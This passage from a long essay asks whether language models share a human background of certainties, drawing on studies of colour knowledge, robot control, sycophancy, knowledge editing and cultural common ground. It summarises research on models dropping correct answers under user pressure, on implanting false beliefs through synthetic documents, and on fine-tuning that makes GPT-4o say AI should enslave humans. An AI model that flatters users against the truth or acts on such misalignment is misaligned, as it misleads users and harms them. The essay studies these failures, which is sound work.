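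GPT-4's explanation for one estimate was that most manuals "I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. A sighted person could ordinarily give this as a reason, but GPT-4 was repeating the language of people who have looked at manuals. Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classify a GPT-4 from about the same date as also trained on images. If this GPT-4 was trained on images too, its performance is weaker evidence for what a model can learn from text alone.

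Models and blind people also differ in which colour questions they answer easily. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, arbitrary facts that a person might never hear. They also cite *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) as evidence that smaller models sometimes name an unusual colour, such as green for a banana, because people write about it more often. Blind people don't seem to make that mistake. A blind person who doesn't know an object's colour can reason about what its maker wanted, but it is unclear whether GPT-4 does this or relies on its much larger memory for text.

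These studies are strong evidence that people can know about appearances without seeing. Blind people can even extend what they have learned to objects nobody has described to them. But they don't always give colour as much importance as sighted people do, even when they know the facts about it. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow took colour into account less when judging which things were similar.

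The studies also don't show that a body is unnecessary. People born blind walk, carry things and burn their fingers, and Collins's example, Madeleine, had a body too. Touch may help explain why Kim's two groups agreed so well about shape, a possibility that Kim and colleagues cannot completely rule out. Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description because they had felt shapes before.

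*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* supports the same conclusion. When blind and sighted people had to express words in silent gestures, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for things they could handle. Both groups might begin "banana" by pretending to peel one. A text-trained model can describe peeling a banana but has never done it, so it is missing much more than a blind person is.

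### From instructions to movements

Robots make it possible to test skill directly. Many recent ones use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, already trained on text and pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes OpenVLA as a combination of the language model Llama 2 and two networks for processing images. OpenVLA's developers divided each continuous part of a movement into discrete steps, so that the model could predict movements piece by piece, as it had predicted text. Another system, π0, instead adds a separate component that generates continuous movements.

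So the same method of prediction can work for words and for movements, but the training data are different. OpenVLA learned to move from robot demonstrations, often recordings of people steering a robot, and text did not replace them. The language model is also only a starting point. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a framework for comparing vision-language models as robot controllers, adjusts every weight in the original model during training.

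According to the survey *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025), the vision-language stage helps robots generalize to new meanings and instructions, and using the robot's own state and generating actions help it cope with disturbances and long tasks. On this account, a model that has read about sponges can help a robot recognize which object to pick up, but the robot needs other training to keep its grip when someone knocks its arm.

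*APT* (2026) makes a similar division mathematically. By a standard rule of probability, for a given scene,

P(movement | scene, instruction) ∝ P(movement | scene) × P(instruction | scene, movement).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how probable a movement is in that scene before anyone gives an instruction, and the other is how well the instruction fits the movement. Suppose a table holds a cup and a sponge. From its training, the robot gives reaching for the cup a probability of 0.6, reaching for the sponge 0.3 and all other movements 0.1. Someone then says "pick up the sponge", which has a probability of 0.9 given the reach for the sponge and 0.01 given anything else. The products are 0.006, 0.27 and 0.001, so the sponge now has a probability of about 97 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

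The instruction changes which movement the robot chooses, but the robot must already have suitable movements to choose from. *APT* therefore first trains the component that produces movements, using half of the data and no language, then adds instructions and trains the whole system. It reports that robots trained in this order generalize better to instructions. Movement training isn't completely separate from language, because the vision-language model that the component works with has already learned from text.

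Other developers have tried removing the camera images instead. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a model first learns to predict movements from only instructions and the robot's own state. The paper reports consistent improvements on later tasks when the method is applied to another design of robot model. Language can thus help a robot learn to move even when it can't see. But each instruction came with a recording of the robot's movements, so the results support adding words to practice rather than replacing it.

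The amount of practice can be very large. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (X Square Robot, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 20 types of robot body, with over a million recorded movement sequences in each pass through the data. The report tests whether the model can control a robot after this general training, before any training for a particular task, and concludes that the general training is already a useful source of ability. If so, skill can carry over from one body to another, and it depends less on a particular body than Dreyfus suggests when he demands one very much like ours.

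### What transfer would mean for Dreyfus

Suppose two copies of a robot's network receive the same demonstrations, but only one has already learned from text. If that copy needs far fewer demonstrations, some of what the skill requires must have come from words. Dreyfus could accept this if the text only helped the robot identify the sponge, because carpenters also tell their apprentices which tool to fetch. He would find it harder to explain if text also improved the robot's grip or its recovery from a slip. The survey's division of labour supports Dreyfus on this point, but it is a general description and doesn't measure how much each stage contributes.

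Transfer in the other direction would support him more directly. If a model answered unfamiliar questions about spills, knots and stairs better after learning to control a robot, that would suggest that bodily practice had improved its understanding. X Square Robot reports a somewhat similar result. After learning to act, its model kept its broad ability with images and language and improved at what the company calls embodied grounding, roughly the ability to connect words and images with a physical situation. But the training also included images and text about physical situations, so the movements may not have caused the improvement. A fair test would compare the model with one trained on the same images and text but not the movements.

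Dreyfus thought that skilled movement takes a body, practice and needs. A robot that picks up a sponge has a body and has learned from practice, although people often supplied that practice by steering it. But it has no needs, and dropping the sponge doesn't matter to it. If robots like this became as generally skilful as people, Dreyfus would have been right about the body and practice but wrong about needs.

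The evidence so far suggests that text can supply most of the facts about bodily life. It can also supply many judgements about how similar sensations are, especially where people have put what they sense into words or numbers. For skilled movement, text mainly helps with choosing what to do. A chatbot could warn the woman washing her car that a gritty sponge will scratch the paint, but she would still have to learn how hard to press by washing the car herself.

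## Do models rely on their background as certain and as a whole?

When the woman washing her car turns away to fill a bucket, it doesn't occur to her that the car might be gone when she turns back. Habermas thinks people rely on their background with this kind of certainty, and that its parts are so interwoven that none changes alone. A model could encode everything people leave unsaid about cars and still not rely on it as certain or as an interwoven whole.

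Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote notes about such certainties in the last eighteen months of his life. *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) connects these notes with his visit to the philosopher Norman Malcolm in 1949 and with two papers by G. E. Moore. Moore had answered sceptics by listing things he claimed to know for certain, such as that he had two hands. Wittgenstein agreed that nobody normally doubts such things, but he objected to the word "know". Someone who knows something can usually say how she knows it, and Moore had no evidence that was more certain than the fact that he had two hands.

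In the notes his editors published as *On Certainty* (1969), Wittgenstein compares such propositions to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn. A historian can doubt a document about Napoleon, but only if she takes for granted that the Earth existed in Napoleon's day. If she doubted that as well, no document could settle anything. Hinges can still change, as when people stopped taking for granted in 1969 that nobody had ever been on the Moon, which was one of Wittgenstein's examples.

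Moyal-Sharrock (2016), in *The Animal in Epistemology*, argues that hinges are enacted certainties rather than propositions, which is why they can end a chain of reasons. On this reading, the woman's certainty about the car consists in her turning her back on it. Other readers of *On Certainty* disagree. If Moyal-Sharrock is right, a researcher who asks a model whether the Earth is round is testing a statement, and the certainty behind it may be something else, as Habermas also thought.

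Even so, both philosophers' accounts suggest tests. A model with such a background should keep its certainties when someone rewords a question or argues with it. It should build on them without a reminder, and when one of them changes, it should adjust whatever depends on that certainty. The best models handle rewording fairly well, as *Humanity's First Exam* showed, but models have done worse when someone argues with them.

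### Twenty turns about a flat Earth

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose four statements that much else depends on: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that the Apollo landings happened. They added a less central fact, that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each test, a user denies one of these statements, the model corrects him, and he keeps pressing without offering evidence about the matter itself. He may appeal to friendship, object that the model only repeats its training data, or use its earlier concessions against it.

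All eight models from October 2025 gave in, usually within three to eight turns. When asked to make itself vulnerable and take a risk with the user, one DeepSeek model replied that the Earth is flat. Eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer, and some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on every earlier model. But Sokol and colleagues got each of them to give in too. Typically, a model first admitted that its confidence only reflected its training data, then accepted that this applied to the claim under discussion, and finally withdrew the claim.

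This test is demanding. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it gave way in any of five runs, and they counted suspending judgement as giving way. They also tried stronger arguments on models that had resisted the earlier ones. They do not report how often models gave way, and they did not test people, who might give way too. A student might well say, after an hour of sceptical arguments in a philosophy seminar, that she cannot be sure the Earth is round.

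Sokol and colleagues think people would more often admit that they can't answer an argument and keep the belief anyway. Few people can say what is wrong with Zeno's argument that Achilles never catches the tortoise, but nobody concludes that runners can't overtake. None of the models did this when they gave way, which is partly true by definition, since a model that kept the belief would not have counted as giving way. It is more informative that the models generally held out as long as they had a rebuttal. They treated the shape of the Earth as a claim to defend with reasons, which is how Habermas describes ordinary, fallible knowledge.

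### What remains after a model gives way

Ordinary disagreement also makes models change their answers. *CausalT5k* (2026) tested several models on 304 cases about cause and effect. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7 percent of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 75.2 percent, although Claude had initially been right more often. Claude also changed all of its few wrong answers to right ones, so it seems to have had a general tendency to switch answers. Neither is a current model, and developers now train against this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy.

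A model can accept a myth when a user pushes back, yet still choose the correct claim when asked separately. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, asked Qwen3.5-35B questions that contained common myths, such as that swimming straight after a meal causes dangerous cramps. When the model corrected the myth, a scripted user objected up to four times. The model accepted the myth at some point in 2,268 of 6,080 conversations. When asked outside those conversations to choose between each myth it had accepted and the correction, it still chose the correction 97.6 percent of the time.

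That rules out ignorance as the main reason. It is weaker evidence that the model kept relying on the truth while it agreed with the user. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so a question asked in a new conversation goes to the same model that existed before the pressure began. The model's behavior later in the same conversation is more informative on this point.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) examined whether eight small open models rely on their background as certain and as a whole. The study included a question only if the model had answered it correctly in two wordings. A user then contradicted the answer, confidently asserted a false one, insisted, and finally appealed to an authority. The table gives results for four of the models. Its last two columns cover only cases where the model had adopted the false answer.

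| Model | Adopted the false answer | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The first two models gave in about equally often, but one returned to the correct answer at the next opportunity and the other hardly ever did. For Llama, much of the difference came from the conversation history. In a later run that kept the final question the same, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the conversation included the full argument, and in 42 of 46 when the researchers replaced the argument with a neutral exchange.

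These are not hinges, however. The questions were mostly trivia, and no model answered more than 21 percent of the original 1,500 correctly in both wordings. The results also depended on the script, since the three models tested with twelve other ways of applying pressure adopted false answers 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average.

Conceding is not always a fault, because certainty about some things is useful only if others stay open to correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models object less to a false statement when the user attributes it to a textbook than to a friend, which is sensible in people. Dutta and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a model that had changed its answer had to consult itself in two new conversations and ignore the argument. On a separate set of 200 cases in which the user's correction was right, the number of correct final answers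 fell from 163 to none.

Some evidence suggests that when a model yields to a user, more than its wording can change. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to detect when a model was about to side with a mistaken user. For one Llama-based model, the probe did 15.2 points better than methods that used only the model's text, and the paper concludes that the model's internal state had shifted. For Falcon-H1R, the text-based methods did better by 8.7 points. However, the probes may be detecting a decision to agree, which a model could make while still representing the user's claim as false.

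To judge whether a person meant a concession, we would look at what they do next. A shop assistant may tell an angry customer that he is right and still refuse the refund. Similarly, we could ask an agent that had conceded that the Earth is flat to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If it planned the usual route over the South Pacific, its concession would look like politeness.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

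Researchers can also try to change what a model relies on. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. For each claim, the researchers had a model write tens of thousands of documents, including news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, that took the claim for granted. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

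They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways. To see whether it affected related tasks, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. To see whether it survived being challenged, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. They also used probes to check whether the model internally represented the claim the same way it represented true statements.

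For most of the claims, the trained models did well on the first two tests. They used the claims in their work unprompted and often defended them with details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning made little difference. One reasoning model considered 350 degrees, which it recalled was common advice, but still settled on 450. A persuasive prompt could also make an untrained model work from a false claim, but that model often dropped the claim in the debate.

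Claims that clashed with basic knowledge of the world were much more fragile. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull to an eighth instead of a quarter. Under this law, a planet in a circular orbit would spiral away or into its star after a slight disturbance. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems and changed its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

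Probes gave similar results. A standard probe usually classified the implanted claims as true, except for the most blatantly false ones. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. Its success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods it caught, because the probe may have picked up quirks of the invented documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

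These results are the best evidence that models have something like hinges. Nobody had marked the law of gravity as fixed, and it seems to have resisted replacement because so much of what the model had already learned agrees with it and conflicts with the alternative. Repetition in the original training text might also explain the resistance, although the figure of 350 degrees, which a great many recipes give, could be overridden.

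Less fundamental certainties were easy to create. A child who grew up with nothing but 450-degree recipes would be certain of them too, so this doesn't clearly set models apart from people. But the invented documents described a whole world in which the claim was true and explained away some of the conflicts it would otherwise cause. The researchers had therefore done part of the adjusting that a person would have to do for herself.

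A follow-up makes certainty look still more dependent on circumstances. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model to accept whatever claim appears between two markers in its prompt. After training on about 10,000 claims, the model went from 9 to 86 percent in how often it answered simple questions in line with a new claim without citing the prompt. These beliefs held up less well when challenged than those produced by Slocum's method. It is also strange to call them certainties, since another person can replace one by editing a line of the prompt.

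Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether models could tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Their method left this ability mostly intact, but it was damaged when a model was trained on documents about a single false claim. So one false belief can disturb much more than the beliefs that follow from it.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower

A background that is a whole should adjust when part of it changes. If someone came to believe that the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, she would also expect to need euros and some Italian to visit it, but she would not expect it to be shorter. Researchers can test this in models with knowledge editing. They find weights that matter for one fact and alter them directly, instead of training the model on new documents.

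The standard test, RippleEdits (2023), checks what else changes after an edit. Early methods reliably changed the chosen fact but often failed to change what followed from it. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they averaged below 50 percent, with frequent failures where the model had to draw a logical conclusion or combine the new fact with another. Larger models did better. Edits to famous subjects such as Paris were more likely to cause logical errors, apparently because the model had more knowledge that conflicted with the change.

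Edits also disturb facts they should leave alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran the test with 100 edits to popular subjects. Two ordinary language models scored between 41 and 65 percent on relation specificity, which measures whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged. These scores are rough because they cover only the edits that succeeded, as few as 18 in some conditions.

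*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the result of an edit as

F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF),

where F is what the model represented before, ΔF is the intended change, and R(ΔF) is everything else that changed with it. Some of these side effects concern the same subject. Others reach facts with no obvious connection, because the network represents them in overlapping ways. An edit that moved the Eiffel Tower could then damage an answer about something that has nothing to do with Paris or Rome.

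So the parts of a model's knowledge are connected, but the connections don't always follow the logic of the facts. This doesn't show that models can't revise their knowledge coherently. Editing weights directly is not much like learning, and Slocum and colleagues found that an advanced editing method did poorly on claims that training on documents had implanted well. People don't work out every consequence at once either. Someone who knows that a friend has moved to Lisbon may still suggest meeting for lunch, as if the friend lived nearby.

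### From insecure code to bad company

The most striking evidence of connectedness concerns behaviour rather than facts. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none before the training. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

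The content of the code was not enough to cause this, because the same answers had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples imply. A malicious person would sabotage a trusting user's program, and the model seems to have learned to act like one. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it does not depend on post-training. It was stronger when the model had to answer in a form resembling the training examples, so the change was broad but uneven.

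Harmless material can have a similar effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers. This shifted its answers on political topics far from economics, and so did training on musical preferences, such as a liking for country music.

Liking country music doesn't logically imply any view on taxes. If the two go together, it is because the same people tend to have both. This connection differs from those tested in knowledge editing, where edited models often missed conclusions that did follow logically. It is closer to Habermas's thicket of facts, norms and feelings than to a set of statements linked by inference.

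Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training spreads so far, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews several proposals. Some researchers have found features inside the network that correspond to a misaligned persona, and can change the behaviour by adjusting them. Others argue that a network learns to behave badly in general more easily than it learns to behave badly on one task only. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on particular questions before the narrow training predicted its scores on them afterwards. This suggests that the change spreads along connections that pretraining had already formed.

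### Many characters, perhaps one background

If training can turn a helpful assistant into a malicious one, it may be a mistake to look for the certainties of "the model" at all. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the flat-Earth conversations may have made the model play a different character who lacked the Assistant's certainty, rather than weakening that certainty in the Assistant. A system that can play both a geographer and a flat-Earther has no single view about the shape of the Earth. Anthropic, where the three work, is confident that the idea explains an important part of how assistants behave, but is less sure how complete the explanation is.

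The characters may still share most of their background, as people do even when they disagree about nearly everything. When GPT-4o gave in and described a flat Earth for Sokol and colleagues, it wrote that ships fade into the haze and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp in a vast room. It changed the Earth's shape and adjusted its explanations to fit, but kept ships, haze, lamps and the difference between day and night. Betley's malicious model also relied on ordinary knowledge when it told a bored user that old medicine might make him woozy. Such bad advice works only if it is right about what medicine does.

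This is a good reply where the background concerns the world. It also explains why a law of physics is harder to change than an opinion, because a change of character may be enough to change an opinion, but nearly every character relies on things falling as they normally do. The reply is weaker for certainties about oneself. The Assistant will say that it has no hands, while the narrator of a story by the same model picks up a cup. Moore's first example of something beyond doubt, that he has hands, therefore depends on which character is speaking, whereas a novelist remains certain of her own hands while writing a narrator who has none.

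## Whose background do models have, and do they share it with users?

A model's training text comes from many societies, some represented much more than others, whereas a novelist who invents narrators from many societies still grew up in one. This matters because, on Habermas's definition, a lifeworld belongs to a group whose members share it. Only some people will recognize a model's assumptions as their own, and even they may be unable to build on those assumptions or renew them in conversation with the model.

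### Shampoo, hair and beard

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, trust and politics. They compared 1,000 of the model's answers to each question with answers from 94,278 people in 65 countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries). People in the United States and Uruguay gave the answers closest to the model's, and people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan gave some of the furthest.

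People know that they hold opinions like these, so the opinions are not quite background. Another of the tests comes closer to measuring background by asking which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, are most closely related. People in Western countries more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people in many other societies tend to pair hair with shampoo, which people use on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

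Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training text. People outside rich Western countries are less likely to use the internet or to produce writing that AI companies can easily collect. Nobody told the model which country to answer for, so the results show its default and not everything it can represent, but the default is what matters for a background. On some dimensions of the survey the model was unlike people anywhere, so its default was not simply an American's.

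### Everyday knowledge in Lingala

More recent models do far better on questions about daily life outside the West. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote questions that an average speaker of their language should find easy. One team spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. The benchmark has 100 local questions for each of 136 language varieties. These have two answer choices, and about 60 percent depend on local foods, customs or other features of a culture. Another 103 questions, meant to suit any culture, were translated into 131 varieties and have four answer choices.

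Some commercial models from 2026 averaged over 90 percent on both sets, but scores varied widely between languages. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model got 33 percent of the translated questions right, when guessing would give 25. The first problem there is the language itself. In Lingala, which is widely spoken in the Congo, the best score was 92 percent on the translated questions but only 72 on the local ones, where guessing would give 50. That gap looks more like missing background, although the local questions vary in difficulty between languages.

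Even the questions meant for everyone contained assumptions. The researchers had to drop one question that depended on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The question's English-speaking writers had evidently not noticed that it relied on a distinction in their own language.

### A free taxi ride

Taarof is a Persian courtesy in which people make offers and refusals they do not mean literally. An Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. An Iranian passenger would insist on paying, but a foreign visitor might thank the driver and get out.

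For *We Politely Insist* (2025), Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues wrote 450 scenes of this kind and had models reply as one of the people in them. In one, an employee's boss gets up to pour himself coffee and offers the employee some, which the employee should decline at first. In another, an employee offers the head of the company a traditional tea, and declining could seem disrespectful. A model therefore can't succeed by refusing everything. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour and agreed with human judges on 94 percent of a sample of 50.

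| | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, did about as well as foreigners. They were rarely rude. A program that detects politeness rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent were what an Iranian would expect.

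When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. So these models had already learned a good deal about taarof, much as other models had learned where cars get washed. The English versions said that the scene was in Iran, but removing that detail made little difference to the larger models' scores. Their responses depended more on the language of the conversation than on where it took place, whereas an Iranian employee in Tehran would presumably still follow taarof if the boss offered coffee in English.

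Some replies were also correct for the wrong reasons. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o replied that in "our culture" the man pays, but the courtesy calls for insisting on paying whether the friend is a man or a woman. Some of the non-Iranian participants made the same mistake.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 further on pairs of replies, one appropriate and one not, which raised its score on new scenes that called for taarof from 37.2 to 79.5 percent. Its score also rose slightly on scenes that did not call for it, so the model had not merely learned to refuse. This is good evidence that a model can learn from text a skill that Iranians acquire over years of dealing with one another. But the model gave only one reply per scene in the test, and taarof can go back and forth several times before someone decides that a refusal is sincere.

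### Which red piece?

Common ground is what each person in a conversation assumes the others take for granted. For example, an Iranian passenger can insist on paying without offending the driver because each assumes the other knows what the offer means. Some common ground comes from a background people already share, and they build the rest as they talk.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, follow the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan in describing how people establish common ground. One person presents something, and the other shows that she has understood it well enough for the purpose. Suppose a man and a woman are assembling a pattern from coloured pieces. He tells her to put the red piece at the top, she asks which red piece, and he says the one with three stripes. She puts it there and asks what comes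 next, so he knows she has understood. Later he can just say "the striped one". Starting with a rough description and fixing it together takes them less effort than it would take him to compose a perfect one.

Fixing a misunderstanding is called repair, and it requires someone to notice the problem and say so. The listener may ask about something unclear, or the speaker may realize from the answer that the listener misunderstood.

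Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They used conversations between people in which one was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 wrote a reply to the same preceding conversation. Its replies were 77.5 percent less likely than the person's to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other had said. For instance, when a student wrote that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, the teacher asked whether she meant a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulated her on the responsibility.

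In real chats, users do most of the work of reaching a shared understanding. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with a model, but in only 3 percent when a person played the assistant. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. In one collection of chats, the chance that a user would correct the model or rephrase a request was 12 percent at first, but 30 percent if the user had just done so.

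The paper also emphasizes that users asked for clarification three times as often as models. This is weaker evidence, because the people who played the assistant asked in only about 2 percent of their turns, no more often than the models did. Their tasks, such as finding a hotel, may have left less to clarify. A better test is whether models ask when they need to. Shaikh and colleagues collected 1,740 opening messages from real chats, some of them too vague to act on, such as "I need to remove a heart". The models they tested, which date from early 2025 or before, asked a suitable question in only about 2 percent of the cases that called for one. When a small additional model predicted where trouble was likely and prompted Llama 3.1 8B to ask, Llama's overall score rose to 54 percent, more than twice the average of the unassisted models. Much of the failure is therefore a habit that developers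 can change.

Users can't always rely on repair once they have noticed that something is wrong. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models mathematical problems, half of which had no solution, and then asked questions such as "Are you sure?" On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99 percent of its correct answers, but also nearly three quarters of its wrong ones. On the same problems, a DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers, but when the user asked only "Are you sure?" it also abandoned 43 percent of its right ones. A user who doesn't know the solution learns little from either reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned what was wrong with an unsolvable problem and then answered it anyway.

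Apparent acceptance may also hide a misunderstanding, so both parties carry on as if they had settled the matter (*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, 2026). A better sign of common ground is whether partners improve at working together. Poelitz and colleagues had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner saw the target pattern and the other had to find its four pieces among 24. Although the same four pieces came up in all four rounds, accuracy did not improve significantly. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

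Pairs of people usually become quicker at such tasks, partly because they form conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements with a particular partner about how to describe something. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) explains that text may not be enough for this because it records the conventional meanings of words, not the meanings two partners have agreed on. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that model agents can succeed at describing things to each other without forming pacts. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), models and people can each develop conventions, but not with each other.

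Users may be partly responsible. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they thought they were talking to a machine.

### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants now keep information from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the product saves short statements about a user and adds them to the prompt of each new conversation. A user who is vegetarian, for example, may not have to say so again. But the saved statements can also cause problems, and *PersistBench* tests whether they affect answers on unrelated subjects or make a model too ready to agree with the user.

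But a record of what someone said doesn't necessarily show what the two parties settled. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant proposes an arrangement that the user may or may not accept. If the user accepted it, the assistant can carry it out when a matching request comes up later. Otherwise, it should ask first. An assistant that remembers only the proposal can't tell these cases apart, and existing memory tests don't check whether an assistant can.

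*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) describes a scholar who starts every session with an AI system by using documents he maintains to restore what they had established. Automatic memory would relieve him of some of this work, but he would also have to know what the system had kept. A doctor who has read a new patient's file knows a lot about him, but the patient doesn't know what the file contains, so they can't take much of it for granted together. An assistant could come closer to common ground by giving the user its account of what they had agreed and letting him correct it.

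### The colonization argument

Habermas holds that people also renew a lifeworld by using it. Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds* that chatbots cannot take part in this renewal and may damage it.

Their argument starts from the distinction between communicative action, in which people try to reach an understanding, and instrumental action, in which they treat something as a means to an end. They say a chatbot doesn't understand what it writes, and its statements are too inconsistent to count as sincere. Nobody can reach an understanding with it, so talking to it can only be instrumental. They argue that as people use chatbots more in their work and private lives, less room remains for conversations that build a common world. Because talking to a chatbot feels like a real conversation, people may also lose their sense of the difference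 between the two kinds of action. In a summary of the paper, Martineau and colleagues give the example of a romance with a chatbot that the user has adjusted to his own preferences. They want people to use these systems only for clearly limited, instrumental purposes.

The term "colonization" comes from Habermas, who compared the process to colonial masters arriving in a tribal society (quoted in Carrigan 2022, *Habermas on colonisation of the lifeworld*). He meant colonization by the economy and the state, through money and power. A chatbot works through language, so it does not fit his description well, although the company that sells it might. The argument also relies on the claim that models merely produce probable sentences, but it doesn't need that claim. A conversation is already one-sided if one partner cannot answer for what it says.

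The argument does not measure whether chatbots reduce other conversation, which is an empirical question. A man who rehearses a difficult talk with a chatbot might then have it with his brother, or he might never have it. Monti sees a different danger in models' use of evaluative language, which can affect the words a community uses to understand itself. He regards this as a risk of domination, even if people talk to one another as much as before.

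### "Delve" and "mug"

People pick up models' words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched unscripted conversation in about 825,000 podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose frequency had previously followed the same trend. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more frequent, 13 of them clearly so.

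Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. This shows that a short conversation can affect a person's choice of words, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

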